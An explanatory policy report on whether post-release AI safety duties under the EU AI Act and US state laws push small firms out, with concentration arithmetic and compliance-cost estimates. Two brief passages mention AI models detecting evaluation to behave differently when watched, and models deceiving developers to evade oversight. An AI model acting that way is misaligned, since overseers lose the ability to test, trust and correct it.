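# Whether safety duties after release concentrate AI deployment in large organizations

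## The question and the argument behind it

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose post-deployment duties, which begin only once a system is in use. A company may have to monitor how its system performs, report serious incidents to a public authority, or retest the system at set intervals. Lawmakers adopt these duties because AI systems can behave differently in real use than they did in tests. A common objection is that the duties cost a small firm about as much as a large one, and that small firms therefore drop out, leaving large organizations with most AI deployment.

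A company with 20 employees and a multinational might both sell CV-screening software that scores applicants and gives recruiters a ranked list. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), counts such tools as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because a skewed ranking could shut out applicants of one sex or applicants with disabilities. When the rules for this type of system start to apply in December 2027, both companies will have to monitor their products and report serious incidents on the same terms. Chapter IX of the Act requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, regardless of firm size. Critics of the Act make the same comparison. TechRound's *Experts Comment*, an article on European start-ups, describes a three-person company and a 10,000-person enterprise that build identical CV-screening tools and face identical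 requirements.

The two companies' duties differ slightly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets every small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) meet one obligation, the quality management system, in a simplified way. That option is open to the 20-person firm but not to the multinational. Their monitoring and reporting duties stay the same.

### What the duties consist of

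Continuous monitoring means collecting and analysing data on a system for as long as it is in use. Under the AI Act, a company must follow a written plan for this, and the data must allow it to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. A company that sells a CV-screening product, for example, might compare scores across groups of applicants every month and follow up complaints from recruiters.

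Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a company to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit drops to ten days for a death and to two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Article 3 defines "serious incident" broadly, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could therefore have to report a screening tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants, even if the tool has injured nobody.

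Repeated evaluation means testing the system again at intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In New York City, for example, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has undergone a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

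*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains why AI systems that passed tests before release need to be tested again afterward. Tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Researchers have also found models that detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in the field. At the center's workshops with about 200 outside experts, participants complained that no trusted standards for monitoring exist, that it is often unclear what to measure, and that money and qualified staff are short. A firm that wants to comply therefore has no established guide to good monitoring yet.

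A firm's duties depend on its role. The AI Act defines a *provider* as the organization that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. Both software companies in the example are providers, and an employer that runs their tools on its applicants is a deployer. The EU's monitoring and reporting duties described above fall on providers, while New York's annual audit falls on employers. So "small firms" in this debate can mean small sellers of AI or small users of it, and a rule may drive away one group without affecting the other.

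### Approval before release, and liability after harm

Lawmakers have two other instruments for the same risks. One is approval before release. In the AI Act this takes the form of a *conformity assessment*, in which the provider demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Monitoring, by contrast, tracks what happens to customers after release. Some requirements combine the two. New York's audit has to take place before an employer first uses a tool, so it works as an entry check in the first year and as repeated evaluation after that.

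The other instrument is liability, the obligation to compensate people harmed by a product. It gives firms a financial reason to prevent harm but lets them decide how, without requiring monitoring or reports. In the EU, liability for software is about to increase. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, explains that strict product liability will cover software and AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the maker was careless.

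A supplier can also be sued under the separate laws on hiring discrimination. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, sued Workday, a large maker of personnel software, over its screening tools. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Duane Morris has discussed a later decision, from June 2026, on Workday's motion to dismiss. Neither decision was a final ruling on the merits. Litigation over an AI product can go on for years before anyone knows whether the product broke the law.

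### Burden, exit and concentration

People who worry about small firms often have several different outcomes in mind at once.

The mildest effect is a heavier *burden* on small firms, which spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than large ones do. They can still stay in business, with lower profits or higher prices.

*Exit* means a firm stops offering or using a product, whether or not the firm survives. *Entry* means a firm starts offering or using one. Discouraged entry is hard to observe because companies that were never founded don't appear in the statistics.

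*Concentration* is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists and competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index runs from near 0, when a market has many tiny firms, to 10,000, when a single firm has the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice's explainer, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, classes a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

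Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, and so the number of firms and the index can part ways. Suppose that two large companies each have 30 percent of the market for CV-screening software and ten small ones have 4 percent each. The HHI is 2 × 900 + 10 × 16 = 1,960. Now five of the small companies leave. What happens to concentration depends on where the customers go:

| Situation | Each of the two large firms | Small firms | HHI |
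|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exit | 30% | ten with 4% each | 1,960 |
| Large firms pick up all the customers | 40% | five with 4% each | 3,280 |
| Remaining small firms pick up all the customers | 30% | five with 8% each | 2,120 |
| Remaining small firms also win customers from the large ones | 25% | five with 10% each | 1,750 |

Half the small firms have left the market in each of the last three rows. Concentration rises sharply in one, barely changes in another, and falls in the third. So the number of firms that leave doesn't show whether a market has become more concentrated. The index can also rise when no firms leave, if customers move to the large suppliers while the small ones stay in business.

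The HHI measures concentration among sellers. The equivalent measure for deployers is large organizations' share of AI use, which could grow even if the market has many small sellers.

### The argument, premise by premise

The objection to post-deployment duties, written out in full, goes like this:

1. Post-deployment duties cost firms money.
2. Most of the cost is fixed, meaning that it does not change with how much a firm sells.
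3. Small firms cannot avoid the cost, share it with others or pass it on to their customers.
4. So fewer small firms deploy AI: some leave, and others never enter.
5. So large organizations hold more of the market.

If the duties cost money and most of the cost is fixed, the burden is heavier on small firms because they have fewer customers to spread it over. Suppose monitoring costs each CV-screening company €100,000 a year. To cover it, a small firm with 50 customers needs €2,000 from each, while a multinational with 5,000 customers needs €20 from each.

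The higher cost drives the small firm out of the market only if the firm cannot avoid it, share it or pass it on. If the firm adds €2,000 to its price, its customers can go to a rival that needs to add only €20, so it has to absorb most of the cost itself. That reasoning assumes that the two products are close substitutes. If the small firm serves a niche that the multinational ignores, or if all its rivals are small and face the same increase, it can charge more and stay in business. It can also escape part of the cost if the law exempts it, or if it can buy monitoring from a specialist that spreads the expense over many clients. Even if the firm has to bear the full cost, it will leave only if the cost wipes out the profit that made the product worth selling.

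The last step, from fewer small firms to a larger share for large organizations, depends on where the customers go, as the table showed.

### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

*Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, states the argument clearly. Its main example is a $2 million compliance bill, which would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20 percent from a start-up with $10 million. The institute moves quickly from the claim that compliance burdens small firms to the claims that they leave the market and that the market then becomes more concentrated. Its evidence includes the profits of small IT firms, the number of small banks and the market shares of web technology vendors, which measure different outcomes. The institute also suspects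 that large AI companies back regulation because they can afford it.

Others make the case with models of company accounts. HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, by writers with first-hand experience of the autonomous-driving start-up PerceptIn, simulates the effect of compliance costs on operating margins and finds it large for start-ups and small for technology giants. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites a Harvard Kennedy School analysis in which fixed compliance costs rise by 200 percent and a start-up's margin falls from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. If nothing else in the accounts changed, that 20-point fall means compliance already took 10 percent of revenue before the increase. Whether real AI start-ups spend that much would need to be checked against data.

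EU lawmakers accept part of the objection. In the recitals to their 2026 amendment, they acknowledge that SMEs and "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the SME limits, face administrative burdens. They eased some obligations but kept the duty to monitor.

Evidence from American employers casts doubt on the premise that compliance costs are mostly fixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses detailed records of occupations and tasks to estimate how much of their wage bill employers spent on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34 percent. The share rose with workplace size, peaked at around 500 employees, and then fell, whereas a purely fixed cost would make it highest in the smallest workplaces. The figures cover regulation of every kind, not AI specifically. The pattern could also reflect exemptions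 for small employers, or the absence of small employers that never started because of the rules. Still, it suggests that compliance may take a larger share of the wage bill at a mid-sized firm than at a firm with 20 people.

The duties may also become less expensive over time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, watch for incidents and send the disclosures to regulators. A small firm might then buy for little money the work that now takes a compliance department. Some people share the worry about large companies but still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls it foolish to claim that AI needs no rules, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers.

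### Compared with what?

"The duties push small firms out" is a comparison, and its truth depends on the alternative.

Post-deployment duties look most costly when compared with having no rules. Even then, the only cost that counts is what companies spend beyond what they would have spent anyway. A company that sells CV-screening software, for example, would do some monitoring without any rules, because customers complain and faults lose it contracts.

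The critics' argument is weaker when safety duties after release are compared with approval before release. A start-up has to pay for approval before it has sold anything, and a delay of some months can put it out of business. A law that moved some of the checking to the period after release could make it easier for firms to enter the market, even if they paid more over the life of the product.

Under liability alone, a firm may pay almost nothing for years and then face a claim larger than its total assets. The R Street Institute prefers clear liability standards to rules that require a monitoring system, a reporting process and compliance staff. It asks whether such rules achieve more than "liability, reputation, and competition" already do. The question is fair, but it concerns safety as much as market structure. A duty that drove some small firms out of the market might still be worth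 having if it prevented enough harm.

A firm seldom faces only one instrument. The EU provider of a CV-screening tool will need a conformity assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, and it can be sued throughout. A comparison that isolates post-deployment duties therefore removes only those duties and keeps the approval and liability rules as they are. Even then, the separation is imperfect. The AI Act makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation, which a provider has to prepare before release, so some monitoring costs arise before the first sale. Monitoring can also offset part of its cost by catching a fault before it leads to a lawsuit.

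Most of the historical evidence in this debate does not separate the effects of safety duties after release from those of other obligations. The R Street Institute's main examples are the EU's privacy regulation of 2018 and the American banking reform of 2010, each of which introduced many obligations at once. If small firms fared badly afterwards, any of those obligations might have been responsible.

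## Duties after release in AI law, and who bears them

A duty after release can push out a small firm only if the firm must meet the duty itself or pays for it through a supplier's prices. The EU's AI Act will place such duties directly on small providers of high-risk systems, and on the employers, banks and hospitals that use those systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but these laws apply to a handful of developers, and most of their requirements start at $500 million in annual revenue.

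### What providers owe in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act imposes the monitoring duty but sets no interval for checks. A provider might test a CV-screening tool every week or every quarter, as long as the effort is proportionate to the risks. The provider can collect the data from deployers or other sources.

Each system needs its own monitoring plan, so a company with three high-risk products has to write three, although the same staff and software might carry out all of them.

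The original Act obliged the Commission to issue a compulsory template for the plan by February 2026. In July 2026, the European Union dropped that requirement and told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 instead. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) introduced the idea of removing the compulsory template and presented it as extra flexibility for providers. But a 20-person firm may well prefer a form to fill in. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the day of the deadline, the firm will have three months to use it before the first duties begin.

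Companies that already monitor their products under other EU safety laws, such as makers of medical devices, can add the AI elements to their existing plans. Banks and insurers can do the same for systems that score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

The two-day deadline for incident reports under Article 73 also covers a "widespread infringement", which means roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A CV-screening tool that unlawfully marks down older applicants in four countries could fall under it. Two days gives a small firm little time to find out what happened, but the first report is allowed to be incomplete. Some software companies may find it harder to adjust to the requirement that they inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A firm used to patching faults within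 hours of a complaint would have to notify the authorities before making such a change. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) put a draft report form out for comment.

The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each member state where the incident occurred. Since the July amendment, some providers report to a single authority instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, takes over supervision when the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products. A small firm that builds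 its hiring tool on another company's model does not qualify, so it would report an incident in four countries to four authorities. The extra work is modest if incidents are rare, but the companies that own general-purpose models, and so get the simpler procedure, are mostly large.

Under the AI Act, medical device makers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, as do providers of certain high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

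Firm size enters the EU rules in several places without removing either duty:

- SMEs and small mid-caps (SMCs) can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan. An SMC is a firm above the SME limits with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.
- Every provider needs a quality management system, which has to include procedures for monitoring and incident reporting. Its implementation has to be proportionate to the size of the organization, though the required level of protection stays the same.
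- The simplified quality management option is open only to SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up that belongs to a larger group may not qualify.
- Maximum fines take the form of a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover. For SMEs, and now for SMCs, the lower of the two is the limit.

### What deployers owe

Many more firms use high-risk AI than sell it, and Article 26 gives these deployers duties whatever their size. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

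Deployers also have to keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. When a CV-screening tool runs entirely on the vendor's servers, a small employer may have no logs to keep. Most of the employer's work is then to have someone who understands the tool review its rankings critically. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial services law.

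A deployer can also become a provider, perhaps without meaning to. Under Article 25, an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifies the tool, or adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The employer then takes over the provider's duties, including monitoring under Article 72. The original supplier has to help with documentation and technical access, and the July amendment adds fines for suppliers that refuse. But a supplier doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so an employer that does so anyway may have to meet the provider's duties without the supplier's help.

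### When the EU duties start

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital legislation, lists Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI systems in certain regulated products. If so, some makers of medical devices or toys that contain AI should already be monitoring and reporting under the Act. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Both it and the European Commission give 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

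The wording of Article 113 supports the tracker. The Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where that article sets another date, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment did not change this general date. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. For AI in regulated products, the old Article 113 had also delayed "the corresponding obligations" elsewhere in the Act until August 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, reproduces those words, but the new list of dates omits them. Taken literally, the amendment brought Articles 72 and 73 forward by a year for these products, even though its purpose was delay.

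But Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems, Article 6, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 6 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. Until the first of those dates, no AI system is legally high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 bind no one. A presentation from the Council of the European Union on the 2025 proposal makes the same point about Article 6, but notes that obligations outside the postponed sections "may already apply".

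Article 111 also leads to this result. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 was on the market before the rules take effect. The treatment of industrial machinery is consistent with this. The July amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and ordered the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028, in line with the other high-risk rules.

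The tracker's formal date is correct, but its conclusion from that date is wrong. No provider has to monitor systems or report incidents under Articles 72 and 73 yet. Providers of CV-screening tools will have to from 2 December 2027, and providers of high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't state this directly, and working it out from several articles takes some effort for a firm without a lawyer. Deployers' duties under Article 26 are in the postponed sections and start on the same two dates.

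Article 111 also gives an advantage to products already on the market, whoever makes them. A CV-screening product launched in November 2027 stays outside these rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling it to new customers. A start-up that launches a rival product in January 2028 has to monitor it from the first day. The advantage may not last long, because AI software changes often, though much will depend on which changes authorities treat as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes.

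### General-purpose models with systemic risk

One set of EU duties already applies to general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, if their capabilities are high enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations developers count to measure computing effort. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

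Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The article sets no interval for evaluations and no number of days for incident reports, which are due "without undue delay". Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

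These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The threshold depends on the model, not the company's revenue, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have the same duties as Google, though few start-ups can pay for that much computing.

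### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward's *State Level AI* (2026). It covers *frontier developers*, who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

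Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is much narrower than the EU's and would not cover, for example, a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants. It includes injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight.

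Under California's SB 53, only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the combination "a continuous feedback loop rather than a one-time compliance moment". Some of these duties cover models that no customer has used yet, so SB 53 is only partly about deployment.

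New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration has already opened.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028.

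Dunne regards the three laws as a coordinated set with shared scope, definitions and core obligations, but their deadlines differ. A developer with an incident reportable in both California and New York has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York, so in practice it has to work to the New York deadline. More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

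No company in this group resembles the 20-person software company, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are far above the revenue threshold. A CV-screening firm that rents access to one of their models has no duties under the three state laws, which can affect it only through the price of access or the terms of its contract. A smaller company that trains its own frontier model would have to report incidents under California's law, but would not have to do the yearly framework review.

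### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a federal counterpart to the California and New York laws on frontier AI, but the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would create one. The Institute for Law & AI explains that section 111 would require frontier AI companies to publish safety information and report incidents, much like the state laws. Section 112 would create a system in which private companies, called independent verification organizations, audit the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run both schemes, with $100 million a year in authorized funding.

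The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these provisions closely follow the three state laws. The provisions would not extend continuing duties to small companies that build on other firms' models. Because the draft would also override some state laws, the main change for frontier developers might be that they send the same kind of report to fewer recipients. ArcaMax, a news site, reported that the override covers state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and would expire after three years.

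OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in the same month. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write the requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating separately. Developers would still have to publish frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits, but they would owe these duties to the federal government.

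### Duties by firm, system and incident

The burden a duty places on a firm depends partly on what triggers it. A company owes a per-firm duty once, however many products it sells. It owes a per-system duty for every AI system or model it offers or uses, and a per-incident duty only when something goes wrong.

The per-firm duties in the table that are in force or due to start all fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's quality management system is a partial exception because small providers must also have one, but they have to set it up before release. Small providers and deployers otherwise owe duties per system and per incident. A small company with one CV-screening tool will therefore need one monitoring plan, while a multinational with forty high-risk products will need forty.

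| Duty | Who owes it | How often or how fast | Owed per | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72: monitoring under a written plan | Providers of high-risk systems | Continuously | System | Dec 2027 for listed uses; Aug 2028 for regulated products |
| EU, Article 73: serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Within 15, 10 or 2 days | Incident | Same dates |
| EU, Article 26: monitoring in use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Continuously | System | Same dates |
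| EU, Article 26: keeping logs | Deployers that control the logs | At least six months | System | Same dates |
| EU, Article 26: notice of serious incidents | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately | Incident | Same dates |
| EU, Article 55: evaluation and risk reduction | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No fixed interval | System (each model) | Aug 2025; older models Aug 2027 |
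| EU, Article 55: serious-incident reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Incident | Aug 2025; older models Aug 2027 |
| California SB 53: published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review | Firm | Jan 2026 |
| California SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | Firm | Jan 2026 |
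| California SB 53: critical-incident reports | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Incident | Jan 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Kept up to date | Firm | Jan 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: critical-incident reports | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Incident | Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audit | Large frontier developers | Yearly | Firm | 2028 |
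| New York City: bias audit of hiring tools | Employers that use the tools | Yearly | System | In force |
| Great American AI Act: transparency and audits | Frontier AI companies | Recurring | Firm | Draft only |
| Great American AI Act: incident reports | Frontier AI companies | After an incident | Incident | Draft only |

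## Which compliance costs are fixed, with estimates for AI

Most EU duties after release attach to a system or an incident, so a provider's costs grow with its range of products and its customers. The objection depends on the part of the cost that doesn't grow. A formula separates the parts:

yearly cost = F + G × (number of systems) + v × (volume of use)

F is the compliance cost a firm pays each year regardless of what or how much it sells. G is the added yearly cost for each system it offers, and v is the added cost for each unit of use, such as the cost of reviewing one flagged event. The burden is the firm's total compliance cost divided by its revenue.

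As an example with invented numbers, suppose F is €60,000 and G is €40,000. Suppose also that CV-screening software produces one flagged event for every €1,000 of revenue, and that each event costs €20 to review.

| | Small firm | Multinational |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €1 million | €1 billion |
| Systems | 1 | 40 |
| Fixed cost (F) | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Per-system cost | €40,000 | €1.6 million |
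| Variable cost | €20,000 | €20 million |
| Total | €120,000 | €21.66 million |
| Burden | 12% | 2.2% |

Fixed cost makes up half of the small firm's compliance cost and about 0.3 percent of the multinational's. So "most of the cost is fixed" can be true of one firm and false of another under the same law and at the same prices. The objection needs only the weaker premise that F is large compared with a small firm's revenue.

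The burden of per-system costs, G, depends on how much each system earns. These costs are 4 percent of the small firm's revenue but only 0.16 percent of the multinational's, because each of the multinational's products earns €25 million. A large company with forty niche products earning €1 million each would also pay 4 percent. For a firm with a single product, the distinction between F and G hardly matters, since neither falls when sales do.

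### Sorting the tasks

| Task | Part of the formula | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the law | Mostly F | The number of laws; some extra work to classify each system |
| Quality management system | F | Somewhat higher with more staff and sites |
| Logging pipeline | F to build, v to run | Storage grows with use |
| Drift tests | G | The number of systems and the frequency of tests |
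| Repeated evaluations | G | The same |
| Triage of flagged events | v | The number of events |
| Incident investigation | v, with some F | The number of incidents, plus the cost of being ready |
| Audits | F or G | Whether the auditor examines the firm or each system |

Drift tests check whether a system's results have changed since release, for instance because applicants have started to write their CVs with chatbots. The EU sets no interval for these tests, so a provider has some control over G. But each test also needs enough data, and a firm with 50 customers may take months to collect as many scores for older applicants as a multinational collects in a day. The formula doesn't account for that disadvantage.

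Incident investigation is partly a fixed cost. The number of investigations depends on the number of incidents, but a provider that might have to report within two days needs someone who can recognize a serious incident and write the report, even in a year with no incidents.

### What the best-known estimate contains

Much of the European debate relies on one set of numbers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of the planned rules for the European Commission. Their summary gives €193,000 to €330,000 as the price of setting up a quality management system, and €71,400 a year as the price of maintaining it. The itemized list shows that the first figure covers more than that:

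| Item | Cost | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | F |
| Training staff | €1,600 | F |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | F |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | F |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 | F |
| Documenting the quality management system | €3,200 | F |
| Documenting one product | €10,000–30,000 | G |
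| Outside review of the product documentation | €3,000–7,500 | G |
| **Total before release** | **€193,000–330,050** | |
| Annual audit | €9,000 | F |
| One full-time employee for oversight | €62,400 | F |
| **Total per year** | **€71,400** | |

The figures come largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey considered them the most realistic estimates. In-house work is priced at €32 an hour, which most of the experts consulted thought too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the oversight job alone would cost about €125,000 a year. Renda and colleagues also excluded external legal advice, which small firms buy more often than large ones.

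The estimate is too high for some firms because it follows medical device law, under which an outside body certifies the company's system. Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted, lets providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A CV-screening company can therefore subtract €68,000 to €105,000 from the one-off costs and leave out the cost of the annual audit.

The numbers are weak evidence that compliance costs are fixed, because Renda and colleagues assumed the split between fixed and variable costs. They treated the yearly costs as entirely fixed and about half of the one-off costs as proportional to the number of employees. Under these assumptions, a 20-person company without a quality management system would pay €187,000 to €269,000 in the first year, or €9,300 to €13,400 per employee. A 100-person company would pay €2,600 to €4,000 per employee.

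Elsewhere, the same study makes nearly the opposite assumption. It prices five technical requirements, including good training data and human oversight, at €29,277 a year for an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. That is 17 percent of the development cost, and the study scales it up in proportion to spending on AI. The method therefore assumes that small and large firms carry the same burden relative to their AI spending.

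Hardly any of this money pays for duties after release. Companies pay the one-off costs before the first sale. The €71,400 recurs every year, but it pays for an auditor and an employee who keeps the management system and documentation up to date. The list has no item for monitoring the AI system itself or reporting incidents. The €29,277 includes €12,800 for a fifth of a staff position under "supervisory measures", which might cover some monitoring. Renda and colleagues finished their manuscript in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the Act, and took the requirements they priced from an earlier policy paper.

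### Who already has a quality management system

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller, who worked for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, used the study's numbers to attack the proposal. Mueller also wrote that a typical SME deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

CEPS, the research institute that led the 2021 study, rightly objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure appears to apply the 17 percent to all AI investment in the EU. The study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk and that companies already did part of the work.

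CEPS's criticism of the €400,000 figure is less convincing. It suggests that Mueller just added €330,000 and €71,400, but Renda and colleagues did the same sum and gave €401,450 as the upper bound on first-year costs for a 100-person company without a quality management system. The real problem is the description of the firm, because only providers need such a system, not companies that merely deploy AI.

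The two sides also disagreed about how many providers would have to build a quality management system from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of these systems out of the official impact assessment because most companies that make AI already had them, and said that counting it would be "misleading".

That may hold for established makers of medical devices, most of which have a quality management system. Renda and colleagues thought SMEs were less likely to have one. They estimated that a company with an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and launch one product, which is €75,000 to €155,000 less than a company starting from scratch. (Their table appears to show the reverse because its two column headings are swapped.) The true gap may be larger, because they wrote that yearly oversight is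 part of normal business for a company that already has a system but still included the full €62,400 for it in that company's costs.

If the large firm has a quality management system and the small one doesn't, the small firm pays more in euros as well as in percent, so the problem here may be worse than the usual objection implies. The simplified option that SMEs gained in July 2026 should narrow the difference.

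Some newer claims may be based on the old figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues gave the same number as their upper bound for the whole world in 2025, and €726 million as their upper bound for the EU. If DIGITALEUROPE took its number from their global figure, it overstated the EU's cost more than fourfold.

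### Estimates built on other assumptions

Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, tried to work out what one particular SME would pay. Their model firm has 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, and spends 15 percent of that revenue on research and development (R&D). They calculated its bill in several ways:

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 cost rate applied to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
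| The same rate applied to R&D spending | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| Software subscriptions, plus 4% of R&D, plus one conformity assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

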